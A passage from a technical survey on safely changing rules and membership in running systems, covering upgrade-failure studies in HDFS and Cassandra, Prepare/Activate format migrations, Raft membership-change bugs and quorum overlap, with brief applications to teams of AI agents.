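In *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Business Processes* (2019), Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues applied the method to four processes, including one for cancer care based on a study of Danish hospitals. Under the old hospital process, a doctor prescribes medicine and signs the prescription, and a nurse then gives the medicine or reports that they don't trust the prescription. A new rule forbids doctors to prescribe while there are new, unexamined test results. The old process doesn't track incoming results, so when the rule changes, a patient already in treatment may have unexamined results that the system doesn't show. The transition requirement is therefore that staff examine the tests, and do nothing else, after the old rules end and before the new ones begin. Neither set of rules would allow this step, because the old process has no such activity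 and the new one allows it only after someone has recorded that results arrived.

Nahabedian and colleagues also tried leaving the transition requirement empty. The resulting process met every written condition, but it let a nurse give medicine without a signed prescription after the old rules had ended and before the new ones began.

The computed controller may do anything that the designer forgot to forbid, which is a serious weakness of the approach. In a process for assessing doctors, the default requirement could have led a hospital to pay experts who had agreed to work for free, so the researchers added a rule against it. One of the drones spun slowly in mid-air between startNew and reconfig because no requirement ruled it out.

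A requirement can also be too strict. For the hospital, "the new rules may begin only if nobody has prescribed any medicine" has no solution, because a controller can't undo a prescription.

All ten reconfigurations in the business study had solutions. Zudaire and colleagues then tried four mission changes on drones already in flight, and a laptop on the ground computed each new controller.

| Change of mission | Drone | Cells on the map | Time to compute | Peak memory |
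|---|---|---|---|---|
| new patrol areas and no-fly zones | real quadcopter | 163 | 7.4 s | 46.7 MB |
| smaller area to survey, because of battery drain | simulated plane | 1,251 | 1.8 s | 16.2 MB |
| from fire lookout to close inspection | simulated quadcopter | 1,834 | 36.8 s | 35.1 MB |
| from patrol to a search for red objects | real quadcopter | 48 | 15 s | 54.6 MB |

Each original mission took half a second or less to compute, and planning the change took about 4 to 120 times longer. The largest maps didn't need the most memory, because the survey and fire missions used a method that steps through the cells without tracking each one separately. The researchers checked informally that the drones behaved as intended, but didn't measure how often a change would fail over many flights.

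### What the proofs depend on

The proofs hold only if the model of the environment is right. In the fire mission, the controller waited until the drone reached the next cell before starting the new mission, and this relied on the assumption that the drone would get there. A strong headwind could make that assumption false, and progress would then no longer be guaranteed. If an event occurs that the controller has no response for, the drone switches to a preset fallback controller, and the proof no longer covers the drone's behavior. Zudaire and colleagues also assume that new software modules load instantly, which leaves out any failure partway through loading.

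The map of situations also grows quickly. In the hospital example, which had only six activities, the old controller had 188 states and the new one 2,291, but the controllers for the change had between 9,817 and 18,667. Zudaire and colleagues covered a single drone, and adding more would multiply the possibilities. Ten drones on the 163-cell map could occupy $163^{10}$ combinations of positions, or about $10^{22}$, not counting what they carry. The computation takes polynomial time in the size of the map of situations, but that map grows exponentially with the number of drones.

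Most of these methods also need one designer with authority over every component. Quiescence works only if every component obeys the order to start nothing new. Version consistency needs each component to report which others it may still call. Baresi and colleagues extracted this information automatically from compiled code, but they couldn't learn much of it from the code of an agent built around a language model, which chooses its next step as it goes. The only safe estimate may be that the agent could call anything until its task ends, in which case version consistency does little better than quiescence.

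Controller synthesis is even harder to apply to agents with different owners, because each owner has to treat the other agents' choices as events it can't control. Suppose the owner of the northbound robot in the corridor doesn't know which rule the southbound robot follows. Keeping to either side might cause a crash, so the only safe choice is to stay out while the other robot is inside. If the corridor is always busy, the northbound robot never gets through.

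Version stamps need less central control. Each agent has to read the stamp and keep both the old and new rules for as long as old messages may arrive. Owners can agree to that without showing each other their code.

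## Running old and new versions side by side

Version stamps help only after every recipient has both sets of rules installed, which takes a while on a service that runs on hundreds of computers. Operators of such services routinely run with some computers updated and others not, and their public bug reports describe in detail what goes wrong.

### Rolling and full-stop upgrades

In a full-stop upgrade, operators shut down a whole cluster of computers and restart it with the new version. In a rolling upgrade, they replace the software on a few computers at a time while the others keep working. Operators who choose a rolling upgrade deliberately run a mix of old and new versions, because a full-stop upgrade would cut off their users.

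Apache Hadoop's *HDFS Rolling Upgrade* describes how to upgrade HDFS, a system that spreads files over many computers. Datanodes hold the files' contents, a namenode keeps the directory, and a second namenode stands by as a spare. Operators first save a copy of the directory. They then upgrade the spare namenode, hand control to it, and upgrade the original. Finally, they upgrade the datanodes in small batches, such as one rack at a time.

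The order matters because an old datanode can communicate with a new namenode, but a new datanode may be unable to communicate with an old namenode. Upgrading the namenodes first avoids the second pairing. For the same reason, operators rolling back have to downgrade the datanodes first. Choosing an order would not help the corridor robots, because they collide in both mixed pairings.

A new version is backward compatible if it can handle what the old version produces, and an old version is forward compatible if it can handle what the new one produces. A full-stop upgrade needs only backward compatibility, unless the operators later want to return to the old version. A rolling upgrade needs both wherever computers running the old version exchange messages with computers running the new one.

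### What 123 failures had in common

In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied failures that occur only during an upgrade, not when either version runs alone. They searched the public bug trackers of eight systems for resolved reports containing the word "upgrade". They then repeatedly picked one report at random from each system and discarded those that described ordinary bugs. This left 123 failures, two thirds of them from HDFS and Cassandra, a database that also runs on many computers.

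Of these upgrade failures, 67 percent affected all or most users, compared with 24 percent of failures in general in an earlier study of a partly different set of systems. The whole cluster went down in 28 percent of the upgrade failures. In some of these cases, the master computer crashed, and the spare that took over crashed in the same way. Developers caught only 37 percent of the bugs before releasing the new version.

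These figures measure the severity of the reported failures, not how often upgrades fail. In an earlier random sample of 198 failures, only 7 involved upgrades. Users who fixed the problem by reinstalling the old version may not have reported it, so the reported failures may be more severe than average. All eight systems are open source, and commercial ones may behave differently. According to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*, outside reviewers reproduced the study's results from its published data.

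About two thirds of the 123 failures happened because the old and new versions made incompatible assumptions about data that one wrote and the other read. The data was in storage in 60 percent of these cases and in messages in 40 percent. A full-stop upgrade, which stops every computer, prevents the message failures, but the new version still has to read what the old one stored. Overall, 57 percent of the failures could occur in a full-stop upgrade.

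Another third came from a clash between the upgrade procedure and normal work. In one HDFS case, a program writing data waited 30 seconds for a datanode that had announced a restart. That was long enough for an ordinary restart but usually too short for an upgrade. When the time ran out, the program permanently marked the datanode as bad and stopped sending it copies, so new data could end up stored in only one place.

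Most of the failures would have been easy to reproduce in advance. Upgrading between two consecutive versions was enough to expose more than 80 percent of them, and none needed more than three computers. Nearly 90 percent occurred every time, given the right versions and workload. But the standard testing tools ran only one version at a time.

### A message and a checkpoint

Cassandra's computers, or nodes, exchange short status messages, a method known as gossip. The messages include an ID for the node's schema, the description of the database's tables. Version 1.0 read a time from this ID, but version 1.1 used IDs with no time in them. When an upgraded node announced itself, the old nodes began a schema migration to update their own table descriptions, and failed when they tried to read the time. With all the old nodes stuck, the cluster stopped working.

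Apache Cassandra's original report, *error in log when upgrading multi-node cluster to 1.1*, describes an error that appeared on every node except the first. Bryan Talbot, a Cassandra user, hit it in a test upgrade and found that his nodes could no longer agree on a schema. The developers released the fix in the older 1.0 series, as version 1.0.11, which checks the sender's version and rejects data it can't read. Operators therefore had to install 1.0.11 before they could safely begin moving to 1.1.

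The HDFS failure involved stored data. A namenode saves its directory in a file called a checkpoint. Newer versions of HDFS kept an index of internal records called inodes, which older checkpoints lacked. When the new version loaded an old checkpoint, it recreated the files but left the index empty. It later saved its own checkpoint without the inodes. Loading that checkpoint failed, so all the files became inaccessible. Apache Hadoop found the bug in internal testing and reported "substantial data loss".

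Reinstalling the old program could not have restored the checkpoint's missing records. Operators would have needed a copy saved before the upgrade, and would have lost everything written since. Haohui Mai, an HDFS developer, found that the first repair didn't cover checkpoints from still older versions, which the upgrade corrupted in the same way.

### Searching for upgrade failures

Zhang and colleagues built two tools based on their findings. DUPTester simulates a three-node cluster on one machine and tries a full-stop upgrade, a rolling upgrade, and adding new nodes to an old cluster. Its workload comes from tests that developers had written for a single version, and it watches for crashes and error messages. In four systems, it found 20 previously unknown failures, 14 of which crashed the upgraded node. It reproduced only 5 of 15 failures from the researchers' own study, because the reused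 tests often didn't create the right conditions.

DUPChecker compares the two versions' data formats without running them. Programmers often declare a format in a separate file and mark each field as required or optional. If the new version adds a required field, it can't read data from the old version, which lacks that field. Such a change crashed upgraded master nodes in HBase, another database. DUPChecker found 878 incompatible changes in seven systems, and 700 of them were certain to cause a failure if the two versions ever exchanged the affected data. But it can't check data without a declared format, and about 80 percent of the format mismatches in the study involved data handled by custom code.

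*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) generates new tests by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random variations of its input. Fuzzing normally relies on fast tests, but upgrading even a small cluster took between 5 seconds and more than two minutes in the systems measured. UpFuzz therefore has to choose which tests are worth running with an upgrade.

UpFuzz first identifies which data in the program's memory eventually reaches the disk, and which of those data structures changed between versions. It then runs each test on the old version and checks that data for features that earlier tests didn't produce, such as an empty list or two equal items. A test with a new feature always goes on to the upgrade and becomes a starting point for further tests, while some of the others skip the upgrade. After the upgrade, UpFuzz compares what the old and new versions return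 for the same request, so it can detect wrong answers that cause no error.

A known Cassandra bug shows why this comparison matters. After an upgrade from version 2.2 to 3.0, a request for one row also returned the next one, without causing a crash. This happened only if a user had deleted the table's last column and the requested row ended exactly at the boundary of a storage block.

UpFuzz found 15 new bugs caused by incompatible data formats in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. Developers confirmed 8 and had fixed 3 of those. Of the 15, 6 crashed the cluster and 4 lost or corrupted data. UpFuzz found 7 of the 15 only when it used its analysis of data formats. It also found 7 upgrade bugs with other causes and 16 bugs that can occur without an upgrade, for a total of 38. Han and colleagues tested only full-stop upgrades, so these counts exclude failures between old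 and new nodes running at the same time.

### Reading the new format before writing it

The safest way to change a format is to add support for reading the new format first, then start writing it in a separate step. Amazon Web Services' guide *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* calls these steps Prepare and Activate. In its example, servers move from the XML data format to JSON.

| Version | Can read | Writes |
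|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | XML | XML |
| 2 (Prepare) | XML and JSON | XML |
| 3 (Activate) | XML and JSON | JSON |

Let $R(v)$ be the set of formats that version $v$ can read and $W(v)$ the set it writes. Versions $u$ and $v$ can exchange data in both directions when

$$W(u) \subseteq R(v) \quad\text{and}\quad W(v) \subseteq R(u).$$

Versions 1 and 2 satisfy this condition, and so do versions 2 and 3. Versions 1 and 3 don't, because version 1 can't read JSON. Operators must therefore move every server to version 2 before any server moves to version 3. If version 3 goes wrong, they can return to version 2, which reads everything that either version has written. Returning straight to version 1 would leave it with JSON files it can't read.

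The method also works for changes in behaviour. Servers often send each other a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that they are running. Suppose the operators want to send it every ten seconds instead of every five. In the Prepare step, all the servers start to tolerate a ten-second gap but keep sending every five seconds. In the Activate step, they start sending every ten seconds. If some servers slowed down before the others tolerated the longer gap, the others might treat them as dead.

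Software can sometimes take the second step on its own. The Apache Cassandra project describes a patch for version 3.11, whose schema had gained a column that version 3.0 lacked. Patched nodes accept both the old and new schema versions, and announce the old one as long as any 3.0 node remains in the cluster. To know when to switch, they need an accurate list of members, and the next section explains how a group changes that list safely.

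A program should also skip fields it doesn't recognise. Developers can easily think their program does this when it doesn't. When Cassandra 3.8 added a column, the upgrade notes described the resulting errors on older nodes as harmless, but according to an Apache Cassandra bug report, each error broke the connection between two nodes and made all requests in progress between them fail or time out.

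Data also needs a reliable version label. Zhang and colleagues describe a failure in Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, in which developers had changed a format but kept its old version number. In a Cassandra case, a node received its neighbour's version only when the two set up a connection. When a gossip message arrived before that, the node treated a sender running version 2.0 as if it were running 1.2. The developers fixed this by including the version in the gossip message. A version label doesn't determine which version two parties should use when they share several. The section on negotiating protocols covers that choice.

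### Two ways of going back

HDFS operators who regret an upgrade can downgrade or roll back. Both bring back the old software, but they treat recent work differently.

| | Downgrade | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Files created since the upgrade began | stay | disappear |
| Files deleted since the upgrade began | stay deleted | come back |
| Service during the change | can continue | must stop |
| When operators can do it | before finalizing, if the storage layout is unchanged | before finalizing |

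The operators end the upgrade with an explicit command called "finalize". After that, they can no longer count on being able to return to the old version. Because finalizing is a separate step, they can watch the new version at work before they commit to it.

A system can lose the ability to roll back by accident, though. Apache Hadoop's *NameNode Failover during HA upgrade can cause DataNode to finalize upgrade* describes a spare namenode that had no record of the upgrade in progress. If it took over from the main one, it sent the datanodes a command to finalize the upgrade, which made rollback impossible. Every agent that might take charge during a transition therefore needs to be told that it is under way.

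Rolling back to the old version also needs separate tests. DUPTester found that Cassandra 4.0 would not start on a certain kind of table that version 3.11.4 had stored. Before stopping, version 4.0 wrote log entries in its own format. Version 3.11.4 crashed when it read those entries, so the operator could run neither version.

Operators can keep a downgrade possible by installing the new version with its new features switched off. In an example from Apache Hadoop, using a new command that truncates files would cause data loss after a downgrade. Administrators can tell users to avoid such a feature until the upgrade is final. Anu Engineer, commenting on an HDFS bug, recommended HBase's stronger approach, which keeps new features off until an operator enables them with a separate command or setting.

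Some projects have begun to apply these practices to AI agents. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes a workspace for long-running teams of Claude Code agents. The workspace upgrades one version at a time and records each completed step, so a failed upgrade can resume. Two early releases shipped without their upgrade scripts, which broke the upgrade sequence, and the release program now blocks any version that lacks one. For irreversible data changes, *OpenAgenet* (2026) tells operators of agent networks to stop new writes and work through a recovery plan, because restoring the old program is not enough.

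A system that checks new versions before an upgrade still needs a way to return to the old version. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested automatic checks on new versions of the components that physical agents such as robots use. The checks accepted all 18 sound versions and stopped 18 of 24 faulty ones. The other six would have gone into service if the system had relied on these checks alone.

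### When the words stay the same but the meaning changes

In about a third of the incompatibilities in the 2021 study, the receiving program could read the data, but the old and new versions interpreted it differently. In one Kafka failure, an old client set the storage time for a record to "DEFAULT". The newer server read the word correctly and interpreted it as meaning that the record needed no expiry time. Older code still used the expiry time, so the system failed.

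AI agents can run into the same problem when they use tools. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested a tool that creates code repositories on GitHub. If the agent gives only a name, version 1.4 of the tool makes the repository private, and version 1.3 makes it public. Kim and Kang ran two copies of each version side by side, as in a rolling upgrade. Whenever a name-only call written for version 1.4 reached version 1.3, the tool requested a public repository. The call was valid under both versions, so no error appeared. Calls that specified a private repository worked correctly on both.

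Kim and Kang's remedy is to record which version of the tool the agent was using when it wrote the request. A later version may carry out the request only if it was named in that record, the original version has retired, and an analysis of the code shows the effect stays within what was approved. They tried this on six waiting requests, three of which would have become public after the change. The method completed the three safe requests and blocked the others. Requiring the original version blocked all six, while approving the whole new release let all six through.

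This analysis works because the tool's source code determines what an omitted setting means, but no comparable code determines how a language model will interpret a sentence. Suppose a team of agents changes the meaning of "done" from "written" to "written and tested". An agent still using the old definition reports an untested program as done, so another agent, following the new definition, releases it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 70 percent of failures had obvious symptoms such as crashes, but in this example both agents would keep running normally.

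Tolerating unfamiliar input therefore does little to protect agents that exchange ordinary language. A language model will usually find some way to interpret an unfamiliar message, but rejecting the message or asking what it means would be safer. Spelling out the important terms helps more, because "written and tested" and an explicit request for a private repository each mean the same thing before and after the change.

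The Prepare and Activate steps also carry over, but the team has to test whether each agent can use the new meaning. Giving the agent sample messages and checking what it does with them is a better test than asking whether it understands, which is weak evidence. Designers could also borrow UpFuzz's method and compare how agents act on the same message under the old and new instructions. They would have to repeat each comparison because a language model can respond differently to the same message even under the same instructions.

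Even if the whole team stops work during the change, agents can later misread notes written under the old agreement. An agent that finds a task marked "done" in a shared file next week needs to know what "done" meant when the entry was written. Each entry should therefore record which version of the agreement it was written under, or the team should rewrite the old entries before it resumes work. The same problem arises if the team returns to the old agreement, because agents will then read notes written under the new one.

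Restoring agents' old instructions and notes doesn't undo the emails they have sent or the purchases they have made. When agents act on the outside world, the change may become impossible to fully reverse with the first such action under the new agreement, long before anyone gives a command to finalize. The team should finish its tests before that action.

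## Changing who has the authority to decide

Agents that decide by majority vote have to agree on who belongs to the group, because five votes are a majority of nine members but not of eleven. The membership changes whenever a member fails permanently or the owners add a new one. Changing the membership safely is hard because it determines which votes count, including the votes on the change itself.

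In most of the research, the members are servers that keep copies of the same records. Five servers could share the job of the coordinator that sets the corridor robots' traffic rule. If a single coordinator crashes, every robot can be left parked, but five servers can keep deciding as long as any three are running and able to communicate with each other.

### Why majorities overlap

A group's configuration is the set of members entitled to take part in its decisions at a given time. A quorum is a set of members large enough to decide for the group, usually a majority. If $A$ and $B$ are two majorities of the same $n$ servers, then

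$$|A| + |B| > n,$$

so at least one server belongs to both. That server knows about the first decision and can block a second one that conflicts with it. If the network splits the group in two, at most one side has a majority, and the other side has to wait.

In *Consensus*, Ongaro (2014) presented Raft, a protocol that uses this idea. Each server keeps a log, a numbered list of decisions. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. A server becomes leader by winning votes from a majority of the servers. Each server votes at most once per term and refuses any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. The log whose last entry has the later term is more up to date. If the terms are equal, the longer log is more up to date.

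The leader adds new entries to its log and sends them to the other servers. When a majority of servers has stored an entry from the leader's own term, the leader commits it, which makes it permanent. Any later leader needs votes from a majority, so at least one of its voters has the committed entry and would refuse a candidate without it.

### Two majorities at once

Suppose the owners want to expand the group from servers 1 to 3 to servers 1 to 5. Even if the old group properly approves the new list, the servers can't all start using it at once. At some moment, servers 3, 4 and 5 may have the new list while servers 1 and 2 still have the old one. Servers 1 and 2 are a majority of the old three, and servers 3, 4 and 5 are a majority of the new five, so each set can elect its own leader without consulting the other. Engineers call this split brain. One leader could then tell the robots to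 keep left while the other tells them to keep right.

Stopping the old group before starting the new one prevents both from being in charge at once, but leaves nobody in charge in between. Leslie Lamport suggested delaying the change instead. With a delay of ten decisions, a new membership list approved as decision 50 takes effect at decision 60. Schultz, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Design and Analysis of a Logless Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* that a slow membership change can hold up ordinary work, because the servers can't begin decision 60 until they have settled decision 50.

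### Joint consensus

Raft's original method, joint consensus, keeps the group working throughout the change by requiring the approval of both groups. To go from three servers to five, it works like this:

1. Servers 4 and 5 copy the existing log but have no vote yet. If they could vote before catching up, the group might have to wait for them.
2. The leader writes an entry containing both the old and the new list, and sends it to all five servers. Each server follows this joint configuration as soon as the entry is in its log, even though the leader hasn't committed it yet.
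3. Under the joint configuration, every election and every new entry needs two of servers 1 to 3 and also three of servers 1 to 5. A server on both lists counts towards both majorities.
4. Once the leader has committed the joint entry, it writes another entry containing only the new list. Each server follows the new list as soon as it receives it.
5. When a majority of the new group has stored the new list, the change is complete. Any servers that the change removed can shut down, and a leader that isn't on the new list steps down.

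Servers 3, 4 and 5 can no longer decide by themselves under the joint configuration, because they include only one of the three old members. Until the leader commits the joint entry, some servers may follow the old list and others the joint one, but both lists require a majority of the old group, so any two decisions share a member. After the commit, a candidate that has only the old list can't win, because a majority of the old group has the joint entry and won't vote for that candidate. The remaining servers follow either the joint list or the new one, and both require a majority of the new group.

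The drawback is that the group needs more approvals during the change. If the owners replace servers 1, 2 and 3 with servers 4, 5 and 6, every decision under the joint configuration needs two votes from each trio. Two crashes in the same trio stop the group, even though four of the six servers are still running.

### One server at a time

Ongaro's dissertation also offers a simpler method, which is to add or remove only one server at a time. The smallest majority of $n$ servers and the smallest majority of $n+1$ servers together contain

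$$\left(\left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} \right\rfloor + 1\right) + \left(\left\lfloor \tfrac{n+1}{2} \right\rfloor + 1\right) = n + 2$$

members. Only $n+1$ servers exist, so the two majorities must share one. As *LeaseGuard* (2025) explains, this overlap makes a joint stage unnecessary. Some servers can follow the old list while others follow the new one, and they still can't make conflicting decisions. Growing from three servers to five takes two changes, and the leader has to commit the first before it starts the second.

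This argument compares each new list with the list it replaces. It doesn't cover two competing replacements for the same list, which the original method allowed when the group changed leaders.

### How a committed decision could disappear

In one example, a group of four servers has the member list $C = \{1,2,3,4\}$. Server 1 leads in term 1 and tries to add server 5, which would change the list to $D = \{1,2,3,4,5\}$. It sends $D$ to server 5 and then loses contact with the others. Server 1 can't commit $D$ because only two servers have stored it and a commit needs three.

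Servers 2, 3 and 4 have not received $D$. They elect server 2 as leader for term 2, with three votes out of four. Server 2 removes the missing server 1, which makes the list $E = \{2,3,4\}$, and sends $E$ to server 3. Two of the three members have now stored $E$, so server 2 commits it.

Server 1 then comes back and stands for election in term 3. Under $D$, it needs three of five votes, which it gets from itself, server 4 and server 5. Server 4 can vote for server 1 because it never received $E$. As leader, server 1 copies its log to the other servers, which overwrites $E$. The table shows the latest member list in each server's log.

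| Moment | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Server 4 | Server 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C | C | C | C | none |
| Server 1 has tried to add server 5 | D | C | C | C | D |
| Server 2 has removed server 1 | D | **E** | **E** | C | D |
| Server 1 has become leader again | D | D | D | D | D |

Lists $D$ and $E$ each differ from $C$ by one server, but they differ from each other by two. Servers 2 and 3 are a majority of $E$, and servers 1, 4 and 5 are a majority of $D$, so the two majorities share no server, as in the earlier three-against-five clash. Any other decision that server 2 had committed under $E$ would be lost too. If server 2 had told the robots to keep right, the new leader would have no record of the order, although some robots might already be obeying it.

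Huanchen Zhang found this case by hand while he and Brandon Amos were formalizing Raft's membership changes for a class at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Specifying and proving cluster membership for the Raft distributed consensus algorithm* (2015), Amos and Zhang weren't sure whether it was a real bug or they had misread the protocol. They also give a hand-written proof that such a clash is impossible. In one step, they state that a majority of $n-1$ servers always overlaps with a majority of $n+1$. For $n = 4$, they count at least six votes among five servers, but the two majorities need only two and three votes, which add up to five.

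Ongaro announced the bug and a fix later in 2015. The same thing can happen with two competing additions or two competing removals, but only if the group starts with an even number of servers and changes leaders partway through. Joint consensus avoids this problem because both competing changes would need a majority of the original four servers.

### Why the fix works

Under Ongaro's fix, a new leader must commit an entry from its own term before it can change the membership. In the example, server 2 would first have to commit an entry from term 2 under list $C$. That takes three of the four original servers, and server 1 is out of contact, so servers 2, 3 and 4 must all store the entry. When server 1 returns, its last log entry is from term 1. Server 4 has the entry from term 2, so it refuses to vote for server 1. Server 1 can get only its own vote and server 5's, which isn't enough under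 $D$.

More generally, the new entry reaches a majority of the old group, and that majority overlaps with every majority of any competing member list that differs from the old group by one server. After that, no server can win an election using an unfinished change from an earlier term, and the change can't take effect. The fix adds little work because Raft leaders typically write an empty entry when they are elected anyway. They only have to commit it before starting a membership change.

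### Changing members without a log

MongoDB, a widely used database, had a method for changing its member servers that its developers knew was unsafe in some cases. Schultz, Zhou and colleagues designed a replacement that keeps membership out of the main log. Each server stores only its latest configuration, labelled with a term and a version number, and replaces it when it receives a newer one. A server does not vote for a candidate whose configuration is older than its own.

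The leader may replace configuration $C$ with $C'$ only if every majority of $C$ overlaps with every majority of $C'$. This allows some larger steps, such as shrinking a group of four to any two of its members, because three votes and two votes can't come from four servers without overlapping. Overlap between neighbouring configurations isn't enough by itself, since a group that changes many times may end up with no members in common with the original. The leader must therefore also check three conditions:

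- A majority of $C$ has installed $C$. Those servers refuse candidates with older configurations, so earlier groups can no longer elect a leader.
- A majority of $C$ has reached the leader's current term. Later groups will then know about elections that earlier groups held.
- A majority of $C$ holds every log entry committed so far, under the current configuration's rules. This carries earlier decisions into the new group.

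A new leader must also relabel the configuration with its own term before changing it, which has much the same effect as Ongaro's fix. In the four-server example, servers 2, 3 and 4 would install $C$ with a term 2 label. Server 4 would then refuse server 1 because server 1's configuration, $D$, still has a term 1 label.

Keeping membership out of the log also helps when servers are slow. In standard Raft, a membership change has to wait for all the entries ahead of it in the log. Schultz and colleagues repeatedly paused log copying on two of a group's three voting servers for 2.5 seconds at a time, with two healthy spares available. MongoDB's protocol swapped in the spares and resumed committing data before the pause ended, while a simulated version of Raft's method had to wait for the slow servers to recover. MongoDB's protocol still needed responses from the slow servers, but only to small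 configuration messages, which they could handle.

### From checking cases to proof

*It's not a lie if you don't get caught* (2026) observes that most consensus algorithms still don't explicitly discuss how to change members. Schultz, Zhou and colleagues wrote a proof by hand for MongoDB's protocol and had a computer explore every possible state of a group of four servers, with tight limits on the number of terms, versions and log entries. The search covered about 345 million states in eight hours and found no case in which a later leader lacked a committed entry. But it can't rule out a failure that needs more servers or a longer history.

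A machine-checked proof can cover groups of any size. To show that a property $\text{Inv}$ always holds, researchers look for a stronger condition $\text{Ind}$ such that

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Init} &\Rightarrow \text{Ind}\\
\text{Ind} \wedge \text{Next} &\Rightarrow \text{Ind}'\\
\text{Ind} &\Rightarrow \text{Inv}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line means that the condition holds at the start. The second means that if the condition holds before any step the protocol allows, it holds afterwards. The third means that the property follows from the condition. In *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol*, Schultz, Dardik and Tripakis (2021) needed a condition with 20 parts, which took them one to two months to find. As far as they knew, theirs was the first machine-checked safety proof for membership changes in a system based on Raft.

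Their proof covers an abstract description of the protocol, not MongoDB's code, and it doesn't show that a change ever finishes. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of joint consensus for the version of Raft in a system called Mercury, including one that a membership change doesn't stay pending forever.

### Servers that vote twice

RethinkDB, another database, used joint consensus and still ended up with two leaders. Jepsen's *RethinkDB 2.2.3 Reconfiguration* (2016) describes tests that repeatedly changed which servers held a table while cutting the network between them. In some runs, two servers accepted conflicting updates as if they belonged to separate groups, and the database lost updates it had already confirmed.

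When RethinkDB removed a server, it erased that server's data. If the server rejoined, it was supposed to get a new identity so that the other servers would treat it as new. But a workaround for an earlier bug let a delayed message bring a removed server back under its old identity. The record of its votes had been erased, so it could vote again in the same term and help elect a second leader. The tests usually needed tens to hundreds of rounds to trigger the bug, and the developers fixed it in versions 2.2.4 and 2.1.6.

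Two majorities always share a member, but the shared member prevents a conflict only if it remembers what it did. An AI agent that restarts with an empty context and keeps its old name has the same problem as the RethinkDB server. It should either keep its votes in storage that survives the restart or rejoin as a new member.

A server can also lose its record of a vote without leaving the group. In 2026, Lim and colleagues at Antithesis, a software-testing company, reported bugs in every Raft implementation they tested. Their test groups always had the same three servers, so membership changes didn't cause these bugs. In one implementation, HashiCorp Raft, a server could handle a heartbeat and a vote request at the same time. A heartbeat from an earlier term could then move the server back to that term just after it had voted in a later one. When the server reached the later term again, it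 had no record of its vote and could vote a second time.

Another bug in HashiCorp Raft affected planned handovers from one leader to another. If something interrupted the handover, the old leader could keep a marker showing that the handover was still in progress. That server could later win an election and then refuse every request until someone restarted it. Lim and colleagues note that Raft's formal specification covers neither planned handovers nor the replacement of servers.

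### What the guarantee covers

With joint consensus, or with single-server changes and Ongaro's fix, Raft guarantees that no term has two leaders and that every leader has all entries committed in earlier terms. These guarantees hold however slow the network is and however many servers crash, provided that servers follow the protocol, send no false messages, and keep their logs, terms and votes when they restart.

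To finish the change, the old group also needs a reachable majority until it has handed over its authority, and the new group needs one to take over. Messages must arrive promptly enough for the servers to elect a leader, because Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's theorem rules out guaranteed progress without some such timing assumption. If a fire destroys two of three servers, the survivor can't vote to replace them. RethinkDB lets an operator force a new configuration in an emergency, but Jepsen warns that this gives up the consistency guarantees. For example, the survivor might have missed a decision that the other two had committed.

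The guarantee also applies only to entries in the log. A leader that has lost contact with the group can't commit new entries, but it can still answer questions from an outdated log. The others may also have removed it without the notice reaching it. Robots should therefore obey a leader only if it has just confirmed its position with a majority or holds a lease that hasn't expired.

### Members who come and go

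Raft needs a majority of all members to make a decision, so it stops if most of them are offline. Some blockchains have to keep deciding with whoever is online. *On the Limits of Consensus under Dynamic Availability and Reconfiguration* (Nieto, Neu and Ren, 2025) studies what such groups need if some members are dishonest. It assumes synchronized clocks and a network that delivers messages on time. Always having more honest members online than dishonest ones is enough if members can only go offline or can only leave the group, but not if they can do both.

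Suppose a group has ten honest members, of whom three are online and sign a decision. Four of the other seven leave the group without coming back online, and an attacker then gets their signing keys. Without ever controlling a current member, the attacker can use those keys to sign and backdate a different decision, along with a false list of later members. A member who returns after a long absence sees three signatures on one decision and four on the other, and can't tell which decision is genuine.

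The attacker can't do the same with the three members who were online, because they replaced their keys regularly and deleted the old ones. To rule out this attack, the group has to satisfy a stronger condition for every past time $s$ and present time $t$:

$$F(s,t) < H(s,t).$$

Both sides count people who were members at time $s$. $F(s,t)$ is the number whose participation at time $s$ the attacker can fake by time $t$, and $H(s,t)$ is the number who have been online and honest at some point from $s$ to $t$. The example fails the condition because four is not less than three. Nieto and colleagues prove that the condition is sufficient, and that no weaker condition that treats all members alike is sufficient. As a remedy, they describe making members sign a transfer and destroy their keys when they leave, even if they have been offline until then. AI agents that run only when they have work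 to do would need similar care if the group's decisions were left to whichever agents were running.

### Members who lie

Raft has no protection against a member that lies. *T-RBFT* (2026) points out that a dishonest leader can send different entries to different followers. Two majorities that share one member can also reach conflicting decisions if that member is dishonest and supports a different decision in each.

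The usual solution is to require larger quorums. If at most $f$ members lie, a group of $3f+1$ members can require $2f+1$ votes for each decision. Any two quorums then share at least

$$2(2f+1) - (3f+1) = f+1$$

members, and at least one of these is honest. With one possible liar, that means four members and three votes. Raft needs only three members and two votes to survive one crash.

An outdated member list is more dangerous when members may lie, even for outsiders who only receive the group's messages. Suppose a group has four members, at most one of whom lies. An outsider can trust a message once two members confirm it, because at least one of them is honest. The group then grows to seven members, of whom two may lie. An outsider who still has the old list will accept a false message that both liars confirm. *Hamava* (2024) describes this problem for groups of servers that exchange messages.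 It also describes how a sender with an outdated list may deliver a message to too few members, who can keep it from the rest if they are all dishonest.

These thresholds assume that only a limited number of members lie at once. That assumption is hard to justify for a group of agents built on the same language model, because a malicious document that misleads one copy may mislead the others too. Expanding such a group from four copies to seven raises the number of votes an attacker needs, but may not make those votes much harder to get.

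## Carrying unfinished obligations into a new agreement

A group can approve a change properly and still lose track of work it has started. When a company changes how it handles orders, some orders will be halfway through the old process, and someone has to decide where each one belongs in the new process.

### Billed twice or never shipped

Van der Aalst's *Exterminating the Dynamic Change Bug* gives the example of a company that prepares a shipment, sends the goods and the bill in either order, and then records the shipment. The company later changes the process so that the goods must go out before the bill. An order may be in any of six states when the process changes.

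| State under the old process | Matching state under the new process |
|---|---|
| not yet prepared | not yet prepared |
| prepared, nothing sent | ready to send goods |
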